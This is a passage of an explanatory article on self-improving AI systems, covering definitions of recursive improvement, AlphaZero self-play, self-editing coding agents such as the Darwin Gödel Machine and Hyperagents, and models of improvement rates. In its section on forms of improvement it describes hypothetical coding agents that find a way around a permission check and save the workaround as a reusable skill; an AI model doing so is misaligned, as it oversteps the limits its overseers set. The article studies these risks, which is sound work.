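# Self-improving learning systems in open environments: why the rate and direction of improvement are unknown

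## What self-improvement and an open environment mean

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour changes in response to data or feedback. Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) works this way: a developer runs a program on many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers score well. A self-improving system also helps to produce its own gains. It might generate its own practice problems, grade its own attempts, keep notes on what worked, or rewrite part of the software that runs it. Researchers have discussed such systems since the 1950s, and they still disagree about how fast one would improve and what it would become better at. The disagreement is partly about the systems themselves and partly about where they learn, since a program learning chess has fixed rules and a clear winner to guide it, while a program learning to run a business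 does not.

### The parts that can change

The core of most current AI systems is a model, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights. Software called a harness surrounds the model and supplies it with tools, instructions and files. Much of the harness can change while the weights stay fixed, including the wording of the instructions (the prompt), a memory of earlier work and a library of reusable skills. The training process lies outside the harness and consists of the code, data and tests that produce the next version of the model.

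Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of how safety holds up when AI systems keep updating, put these parts into one notation. The state of a system at time t, written Sₜ, consists of the computing base it runs on, its stored artefacts (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and its model parameters. An improvement round starts from that state and some recent experience. An updater proposes a set of candidate changes, an evaluator guides the choice of one of them, Δₜ, and the system commits it:

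Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ)

This formula does not guarantee that the new state is better than the old one. An evaluator that cannot detect certain flaws will readily approve changes that have them. We therefore need to define self-improvement more strictly than self-change, as a lasting gain in a system's performance that the system helped to produce.

### Three forms of improvement, one of them recursive

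Systems differ in how long a change lasts, which parts can change, and how much of the loop runs without outside help. Gong and colleagues stress that these properties need not increase together, and use them to distinguish three forms of improvement.

*Local improvement* is a revision within a single task. For example, a chatbot drafts an answer, checks it and corrects a sum, but retains nothing, so it can make the same mistake the next day. *Persistent system adaptation* carries a change into later tasks. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents (models that write and run software) that find the same way around a permission check. One gives an unsafe answer and keeps no trace of it. The other saves the workaround as a skill, earns a high score for it and uses it again, and a model trained on its work may learn the workaround too. *Recursive development* alters the procedure that generates,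 evaluates or admits later changes. For example, an agent might rewrite the routine it uses to look for its own faults.

Self-improvement is recursive only when it changes how the system improves. Under a fixed procedure, each round of improvement uses the same means as the round before. A student who works through a textbook knows more every week, but one who also learns how to study may learn more per week. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. Hyperagents, one of the systems the survey covers, pairs an agent that does the tasks with a second, editable agent meant to improve the pair's work.

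*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, separates the learner, which does the task, from the improver, which changes the learner. It classifies a component by how the system uses it rather than where it is located. For example, a stored note about gripping a cup belongs to the learner, while a note about which repairs tend to work belongs to the improver, even if both are in the same file.

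A change to the improver may also make it worse, so calling a gain recursive requires a further check. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) compares a successor with the version that helped to make it. The successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a greater one with the same resources. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds an experimental control, in which researchers keep the initial improver in place while the rest of the system develops. If the system does just as well with the initial improver, revising the improver contributed nothing. A rising benchmark score cannot show whether the revision helped. Gong and colleagues make the same reservation about an existing coding agent that rewrites its own control code and scores better afterwards. They say that whether this is recursive depends on how the rewriting affects later rounds.

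Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each gain raises the capacity to make the next one. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, points out that a program may crash if it alters the lines it is executing. In practice it would edit a copy and start the copy, so the improvement would pass from a parent to a child. The popular picture of a single program editing its own code is therefore misleading.

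A system that builds a successor need not work alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can improve recursively. Turchin likewise proposes treating an AI and the people working on it as the unit that improves. His example was Google, which in 2018 had neural networks that designed other neural networks, though people still did many of the steps. He also remarks that nobody can design a modern processor without a powerful computer. By that standard, the computer industry has been improving recursively for decades, which suggests that recursive improvement need not become explosive.

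### Closed and open environments

The meaning of "open environment" is less settled than that of "self-improvement". Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found no consensus on what separates open-ended learning from related concepts such as continual learning. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) reported that there was still no rigorous definition.

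Researchers at least agree that openness is more than size. Chess has more possible positions than any computer could list, but no game of chess will ever contain a new kind of piece. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that a closed system can be complex, but an open one allows real novelty, because what an agent might do or observe has practically no bound. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended process by novelty alone, as one that, over an infinite horizon, keeps producing things an observer considers new. This seems too broad, since a stream of random pictures might qualify. The information-theoretic proposal is narrower and requires that an agent can keep acquiring *useful* information about its environment, enough to keep improving its performance.

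How a system improves depends mostly on four features of its environment: the rules, the available actions, the measure of success, and stability over time. A closed environment has fixed rules, a limited set of actions, and an exact measure of success. In an open environment, the tasks, the available actions, or the measure of success are not fixed in advance. Most real settings are between the two.

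| Feature | Chess | Fixing software against a set of tests | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and fully known | Mostly fixed by the programming language | Partly unknown, and open to dispute |
| Actions | The legal moves | Any change to the code | Practically unbounded |
| Measure of success | Win, draw or loss | The tests pass or fail, but may miss faults | Several measures, often late and in conflict |
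| Stability | Complete | Changes as the software grows | Changes constantly, partly in response to what the system does |

Most experience with self-improvement comes from the left side of this table. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed check their progress against a closed target that a machine can verify. The paper presents its extension to open worlds, where nobody can list the possible situations beforehand, as a projection.

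### Five cases

A chess program that plays against itself has an environment that is closed on all four counts. The program generates its own games and keeps what it learns, so this is self-improvement and a persistent adaptation. Turchin notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, passed the best humans in this way after some hours of training, and "without recursion". His description of the set-up shows why he discounts recursion. Besides the two copies that play, a rather unintelligent piece of software arranges the games and updates the network, and this software never improves. One could object, with some force, that the opponent does improve, so each gain leads to better games for the program to learn from. Even a closed game therefore contains a little of the feedback that defines recursion, but only in the supply of opponents.

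A spam filter that its operator retrains every night is a learning system, but hardly a self-improving one. Users report unwanted mail, and the operator's script does the retraining. The filter contributes only indirectly, by determining which messages reach the inbox and so which ones users can report. It has two actions, deliver or block, and a fairly clear measure of success, but spammers change their methods in response to it. An environment can therefore be closed in its actions and open over time.

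A frozen chatbot operates in a wide-open environment, because users may ask for anything, but it hardly learns. It can revise an answer when a user complains, which is local improvement, but the revision is lost when the conversation ends. The openness of an environment is therefore separate from whether the system in it learns. If the company later trains a new model on the stored conversations, the chatbot becomes part of a larger learning system. Whether the system learns then depends on whether one counts only the chatbot or also the company's training process.

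An agent that keeps notes between tasks also has frozen weights, but its memory changes and the change lasts. If better notes lead to better work, this is self-improvement by persistent adaptation. It becomes recursive when the notes begin to govern how the agent makes later notes or decides which ones to trust. The field uses the term more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that software researchers now apply "recursive self-improvement" to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory around an unchanging model. Some of those loops revise their own improvement procedure and others do not, so the term alone doesn't show which kind a system is.

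A company whose models help build their successors has a recursive structure, even though no single program rewrites itself and people set the goals and approve the results, if the new models make the company better at producing the models after them. Whether they do, and by how much, is an empirical question. More code or more experiments would not be enough if the next model were no easier to make. The environment includes closed tasks, such as making a program run faster, and open ones, such as deciding which research question is worth a month of work.

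### An old idea and an old doubt

The proposal that machines should improve themselves is as old as AI research. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that programmers build a "child machine" and educate it, since writing an adult mind directly would take too long. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, listed self-improvement among its topics. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any human could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence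 explosion" would follow.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because they show that a better designer would exist but not that the next improvement would be as easy to find as the last. If each step is harder than the one before, a chain of ever better designers can still slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularised the idea, included the missing condition in his definition of "seed AI". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a system whose self-improvement expands its capacity to improve, not merely its performance.

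Other researchers doubted that the chain would start at all. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews their argument that it is a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy", to expect any program to improve itself without limit. Their main evidence was fifty years of failure. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning needed, worked well for a time and then stalled. There was also a theoretical reason for doubt. To learn quickly, a learner must favour some kinds of hypothesis over others, but a stronger bias narrows the range of things it can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck.

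Hall replies that the same reasoning would imply that evolution could never get past single-celled life. He gives more weight to the example of science. An individual scientist has a limited memory, a limited life and fixed habits of thought, but the scientific community has no obvious ceiling, because different people try different biases and some turn out to be right. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which is a reason to expect a slower start than Good did. Some of his supporting judgments now look wrong, such as his expectation that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers before they were programmers. His argument from science does not depend on that forecast, but its analogy between AIs and scientists could be weak, because copies of one model may share their biases in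 a way that scientists do not.

That worry has returned in a dispute over the word "self". In the essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. He argues that today's AI agents are many instances of the same training, and that a sealed loop of them would resemble a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. The loop needs a source of fresh signal and a way to correct it. Salvaggio draws on *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment, and the quality of that signal as the limit on how far the loop can improve. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) mentions blunter critics, who call the talk of self-improvement a "bait and switch" for faster coding under human control.

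Defenders of the term "self-improvement" tend to mean something modest by it. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" is purely structural and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts a loop as self-improving if the thing it changes includes the system that runs the loop. Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides say what they count as part of the system, since a laboratory taken as a whole can qualify even though a model on its own seldom does. They can still disagree about how much of the judgment within that system comes from people. This matters because Turchin is surely right that human thinking speed limits any loop that has to wait for it. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the phrase *autonomous* recursive self-improvement for the case where AI systems do most of the work with limited human direction.

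### How fast, and towards what

Neither the definitions nor Good's argument fixes the rate of improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the existence of a feedback loop does not imply any particular growth law. Improvement through the same loop can accelerate, continue steadily or die out, depending on how much each gain helps with the next and how much harder the next one is.

The direction of improvement is a separate unknown, which knowing the rate would not settle. Good raised it too. In 1965 he wrote that later machines would be designed by earlier ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In his 1959 lecture, he left open whether the result would be a utopia or the end of the human race. A chess program can improve quickly towards a goal that everyone understands, while the agent that saves a way around a permission check may change slowly and still end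 up behaving in ways its owners never chose. The rate and direction both depend on the evaluator, the part of the loop that decides which changes to keep. Revising the evaluator can let more changes through in each round, and it also alters what counts as an improvement.

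## How learning differs between closed and open environments

AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is one of the clearest cases of fast self-improvement. It began with random moves and surpassed a world-champion chess program in four hours. Most of the board-game features that made this possible are missing elsewhere. Removing them one at a time shows how much the speed of learning depends on each, and how much harder it becomes to predict the course of learning.

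### Why self-play works so well in a board game

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and almost nothing else. Its core is a neural network that takes a position and returns two outputs. One, **p**, is a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The other, v, is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move the program simulates 800 continuations, guided by **p** and v, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts give a second list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because the search has looked ahead. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

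l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong estimates of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The adjusted network guides the next searches, which find better moves, and those moves become the next training targets.

This loop depends on the game being closed. Because the rules are exact, AlphaZero can simulate any line of play without error. It can generate as much training data as its hardware allows, which in chess meant 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 games a second. Each game ends in an indisputable result. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is never much too weak or too strong to learn from. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, adopted a new version only if it won at least 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero improved without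 this check.

| Game | Program overtaken in training | Time needed | Full training | Self-play games | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

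The training hours understate the computation involved, because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. A single chip would have needed about five years for the chess games alone. More hardware can shorten training in a closed environment because thousands of copies of a game can run at once.

The size of a game affects learning less than one might expect. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. AlphaZero still overtook the leading shogi program in half the time it took to overtake the leading chess program, although the shogi program may have been easier to beat. The text calls it surprising that one architecture could learn chess, shogi and Go. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned in chess helped it in shogi.

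### Taking the conditions away

Slow or costly feedback has the most direct effect on how fast a system learns. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns by forecasting real events. They chose questions that resolve the next day because a weekly benchmark gave results too rarely. Even then, each question yields only one result, and more hardware cannot make it arrive sooner. Slow feedback also makes progress harder to measure. The team had to average over several days because a single day's questions were too few to rank systems reliably. But if the results are exact, slow feedback does not by itself change what the system is learning to do.

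In an open environment, there may be no way to check success. A program that learns to accept or reject research papers, for example, can only learn from past reviewers' verdicts, so its score measures agreement with reviewers rather than the quality of the papers. The score may rise as quickly as it would in a game, and researchers might predict that rise well, without knowing whether the program has become a better judge. Errors in the measure can also push a system in a direction nobody intended, a problem called drift.

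Experience loses value when the world changes. A chess game from the first day of training is still valid years later, but a lesson about last year's prices may now mislead. Some of what a system learns in each round therefore only replaces outdated knowledge, and its score can fall even though the system is no worse than before, so past progress becomes a poor guide to future progress. Forecasting is also hard to train on past events, because an agent with a search engine can look up what happened. Chen and colleagues therefore save the evidence their system gathers while a question is still open, and train on that.

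AlphaZero has a complete list of its actions. Its chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. A program that can rewrite its own code has no such list and no simple way to exclude bad choices. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, and only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code. Much of the effort therefore goes into versions that fail. It is also hard to predict when progress will come, because one useful change that nobody had thought of can make many others possible.

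### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A changing world can also make a neural network forget. The same weights store many skills, so training on new material can overwrite old material. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network to add one to other digits, and then to add two. Its accuracy on the first set of sums fell sharply soon after the second round of training began. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, but they then have to store the old examples and keep training on them.

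Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each involving telling apart two new kinds of picture. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. The later tasks were no harder, so the networks had become worse at learning. Resetting a small share of little-used units during training largely prevented the decline. Those networks were tiny by current standards, and it is less clear how severe the problem is in large language models or how well resetting units works there.

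Both problems still affect how researchers design self-improving systems. Many researchers leave the model's weights frozen and change only the software around it. Chen and colleagues update the weights, but they warn that stability under a changing stream of events is "not guaranteed". Their system also writes lessons as text, partly to avoid the instability that weight updates can cause.

### A coding agent that edits itself

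The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic software, so Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple agent made of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. An archive keeps every later version that can still edit code. In each round, the system selects a parent from the archive. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent adds the improvement to its own code, and the system tests the resulting child on coding tasks.

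The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is its number of working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight drops to about that of the weaker one. The search therefore keeps returning to agents that seem mediocre but might lead to better agents.

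After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

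Most of this 30-point gain did not require the improver to get better. In a control run that kept the initial agent as the improver throughout, the score still rose 19 points, to 39%. The other 11 points are the evidence for recursive improvement, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the full run cost more than twice as much as the control. Removing the archive instead, so that the system always modified its latest working version, lowered the score much more, to 23%.

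The control run improved early and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer full run would have kept improving. By the end, the full run roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had built around the same model, which scored 51% on the same tasks. The best commercial systems scored higher. The frozen model probably limits how much changes to the surrounding software can improve performance.

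The gains carried over unevenly to other models and tests. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks there when it used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the starting agent. It also did well on Polyglot, with 28.9%. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point over the starting agent when both used a different model. Humans had fixed the model, the tests, the selection rules and the instructions for diagnosing failures. The diagnosing model could even read the hidden tests, although the researchers found no sign that agents had copied answers from them. Few open environments offer such detailed feedback.

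Later systems have revised parts of this design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

### Making the improver editable

Getting better at coding helps an agent edit its own code, but getting better at poetry would not. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this overlap between the task and self-improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this dependence by putting two agents into one editable program, with a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The researchers ran each method five times and reported medians.

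In coding, the results were similar to those of the earlier system. The researchers also tested the method outside coding, in one 100-round run that covered both predicting conference reviewers' verdicts and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Accuracy in predicting verdicts on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting score of zero is misleading, because the first agent only failed to give its answers in the required format. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand, it reached 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 71%.

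In the robot task, the system practised writing rewards for walking and then had to write one for raising the body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand tall and stay there. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, which is a better solution. Their median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for the direct reward.

The best evidence that the improver itself had improved comes from a transfer test. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for Olympiad mathematics. They measured the gain of the best new grader over the starting one:

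| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both agents | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so skill at improving had carried over to a new subject. The meta agents had built tools for tracking scores and a memory of earlier attempts. One memory entry recorded that a change had gone too far: the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The next version tightened the criteria again.

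But the transferred agents' advantage was mostly a head start. The graders began at zero, again because of their output format, so there were plenty of easy gains to make. In longer runs of 200 rounds, where the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred agents reached 64% and agents without the transfer reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the team started with a strong human-designed grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%. A 100-round run on papers and robots used about 84 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models process).

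Here too, humans fixed the model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Learning from real events

EvoForesight, a forecasting system by Chen and colleagues, learns in a more open environment. Each day it collects news from 125 websites and writes questions about what will happen the next day. One group of agents searches for evidence and another turns it into probabilities. After the events, the system adjusts the weights of the model that makes the predictions and turns records of past forecasts into written skills for later ones.

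The skills improved the forecasts, but by less each round. The team measured this with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Without skills, the score was 0.135. Skills from 88 forecasting records lowered it to 0.128, those from 186 records to 0.123, and those from 262 records to 0.122. Weight updates on a smaller model followed a similar pattern over two rounds, lowering the score from 0.651 to 0.636 and then to 0.630.

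Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that the gains "compound rather than saturate". They attribute the slowdown to the growing breadth of the skills, which covered 168 subject areas after the first round and 479 after the third. Many of these areas are rare in the test questions. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the test understates the later gains. But it doesn't show that the gains compound, which would require one round to make the next gain larger or take fewer tokens. Extracting skills took about 300,000 tokens per record in every case, or nearly 80 million for all 262 records.

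The complete system ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, an outside forecasting leaderboard. In the team's own tests, it also had the best overall rating with each of four language models, although its lead over the nearest rival ranged from 0.5 to 10.7 rating points. These rankings compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the lead came from self-improvement. Humans designed the division of labour, the sources and the learning procedure, and the weight updates did not change the searching agents. The system comes closest to recursion in its supply of questions, which it makes harder by studying its own mistakes. This partly replaces the well-matched opponent in self-play.

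### Does openness make improvement faster?

One argument for open environments is that a system eventually learns all it can from a fixed set of tasks. In chess, for example, most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so there is a point beyond which no program can improve. An open environment has no such limit, but we can't infer from this how quickly a system will learn in one.

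Some forecasting results do favour openness. Chen and colleagues compared questions built from fixed templates with questions a model wrote freely from the news. On the templates, learned skills mainly reduced the number of tool calls, from 32 to 18 per question, without loss of accuracy. On the free questions, the average error of numerical forecasts fell by about a third, from 3.40% to 2.31%, while tool calls rose from 30 to 34. The larger gain in accuracy therefore came from the more open task, but that task also had more error to remove. When the system aimed new questions at its own weaknesses, the gains were useful but modest. It extracted 7% more skills from the same number of records, and training on the harder questions improved the Brier score by 1.6%.

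The Darwin Gödel Machine did far better with its archive, a method its designers call "open-ended exploration", than without it. However, only the search for new agents was open. The tasks were fixed and the tests gave clear results, so the experiment is better evidence for combining an open search with a closed measure of success than for claims about open environments.

None of these experiments tested one learner with the same computing power on closed and open versions of the same task. But the closed tasks supplied much more feedback. AlphaZero had 44 million certain results from nine hours of chess, while EvoForesight built its skills from 262 forecasting records. A learner may gain more from a real event than from a game of chess, but it would have to gain far more to make up the difference. Openness probably slows improvement in most cases, except where the learner has little left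 to gain from a closed task or where easy, reliable checks are still available in the open setting.

### Learning after release

Laboratories are interested in models that keep learning while people use them. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google was studying whether a model could do this after its training ended. Hassabis, whose company built the game-playing system AlphaZero, added that the real world is "way messier" than a game. The article calls this kind of learning recursive self-improvement, but a model that keeps learning by a fixed procedure is not recursive in the strict sense. The article also reports that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a different project, because such a system could help build new models without changing its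 own weights.

Released products learn less on their own. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still described most AI systems as having frozen parameters and improving through outside updates. But agents that keep notes or build tools can learn after release. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, rewrites its own tools as it works on a problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes it as the first software agent to evolve continuously while running. The code for the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents is public, so other developers can run the same kind of self-improvement loop with models they choose.

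## What a rate of improvement is, and how feedback can change it

A rate of improvement is the change in some measure of ability over time. AI researchers use two general measures, the time horizon and the capabilities index. The same series of models can gain a constant amount each year on the index while its time horizon multiplies each year, so saying that progress is accelerating means little without specifying the measure. Once the measure is fixed, a few short equations show how feedback could speed progress up or let it fade, and why the outcome depends partly on how long each round of improvement takes.

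### Two measures of the same progress

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model runs, which may be only minutes per task.

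A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Single benchmarks are poor for following long trends, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

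Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Weak and middling models were both tested on the easy benchmarks, and middling and strong models were both tested on the hard ones, so the fit can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, to 0 and its slope α_b to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

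These numbers have no natural unit. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would fit the data equally well. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, in roughly a straight line. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with METR's time horizons and found that, in minutes,

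time horizon ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Under this formula, each one-unit gain on the index multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The table shows a hypothetical series of models that starts at GPT-4's capability and gains 0.55 units a year.

| Year | Capability | Gain in the year | Time horizon | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
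| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

Progress looks steady in the capability column and explosive in the horizon column because the capability index is logarithmic. On WinoGrande, the predicted odds of a right answer are e^C, or about 5 to 1 for GPT-4 and 14 to 1 for GPT-5, so the index C is the logarithm of these odds. Anything that multiplies at a constant rate becomes a straight line when we take its logarithm.

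Chess ratings have the same property. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in a straight line, so their strength has grown exponentially. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers sometimes describe this improvement as only linear because they measure it in Elo.

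A more useful test of acceleration is whether the index is rising faster than before. Under the formula, this is equivalent to the horizon's doubling time getting shorter. At 0.55 units a year the horizon doubles about every four months, and at 1.1 units it would double every two months. The equivalence depends on the formula, which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among models up to 2025. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison on its own scale, where five points matched roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. It also warns that other things we care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

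### What the quantity A should stand for

Models of self-improvement usually centre on one quantity, A, for how good the AI is. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what A should represent. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and some would define it as the ability to learn efficiently rather than as the range of tasks a system can do. Even if researchers agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to decide how far apart to place the systems on a scale.

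A change of scale alters some conclusions about growth but not others. If A grows in proportion to its size, so that dA/dt = kA, then A grows exponentially, while B = ln A grows linearly, with dB/dt = k. But if A rises towards a *vertical asymptote*, a date before which it passes every finite value, then ln A has an asymptote on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Similar measures always have vertical asymptotes on the same dates.

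Two measures of the same improvement can show different rates. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the average time between failures grows tenfold at each stage, while accuracy goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If the errors vanished, the time between failures would become infinite, but accuracy would only reach 100%. Ord argues that the METR time horizon behaves rather like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but a system with that reliability could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

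Many modellers avoid the problem by letting A measure efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so if the required computing power falls to a third, A triples. This definition gives A a natural unit but leaves open how efficiency relates to ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) separates gains in running models from gains in training them. When running a model takes less computing power, a company can run proportionally more copies of it as researchers. When training takes less, the company gets a better model rather than more copies, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that the improvement is worth a proportional increase in researchers. They call this assumption "potentially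 questionable", since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ord therefore describes such models as covering a *labour* explosion, and treats them as a rough lower bound because real systems could also gain in intelligence.

### The standard growth model

The simplest equation for improvement that feeds on itself is

dA/dt = k·A^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, k sets the pace and p describes the feedback. Dividing by A gives the proportional gain per year, or growth rate, which is k·A^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If p equals 1, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A approaches infinity in a finite time. Even with p below 1, A can rise faster than a straight line. For example, at p = ½ it grows with the square of time.

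The equation does not explain where p comes from. For that, modellers borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how researchers produce new technology:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate of A halves by the time A has quadrupled.

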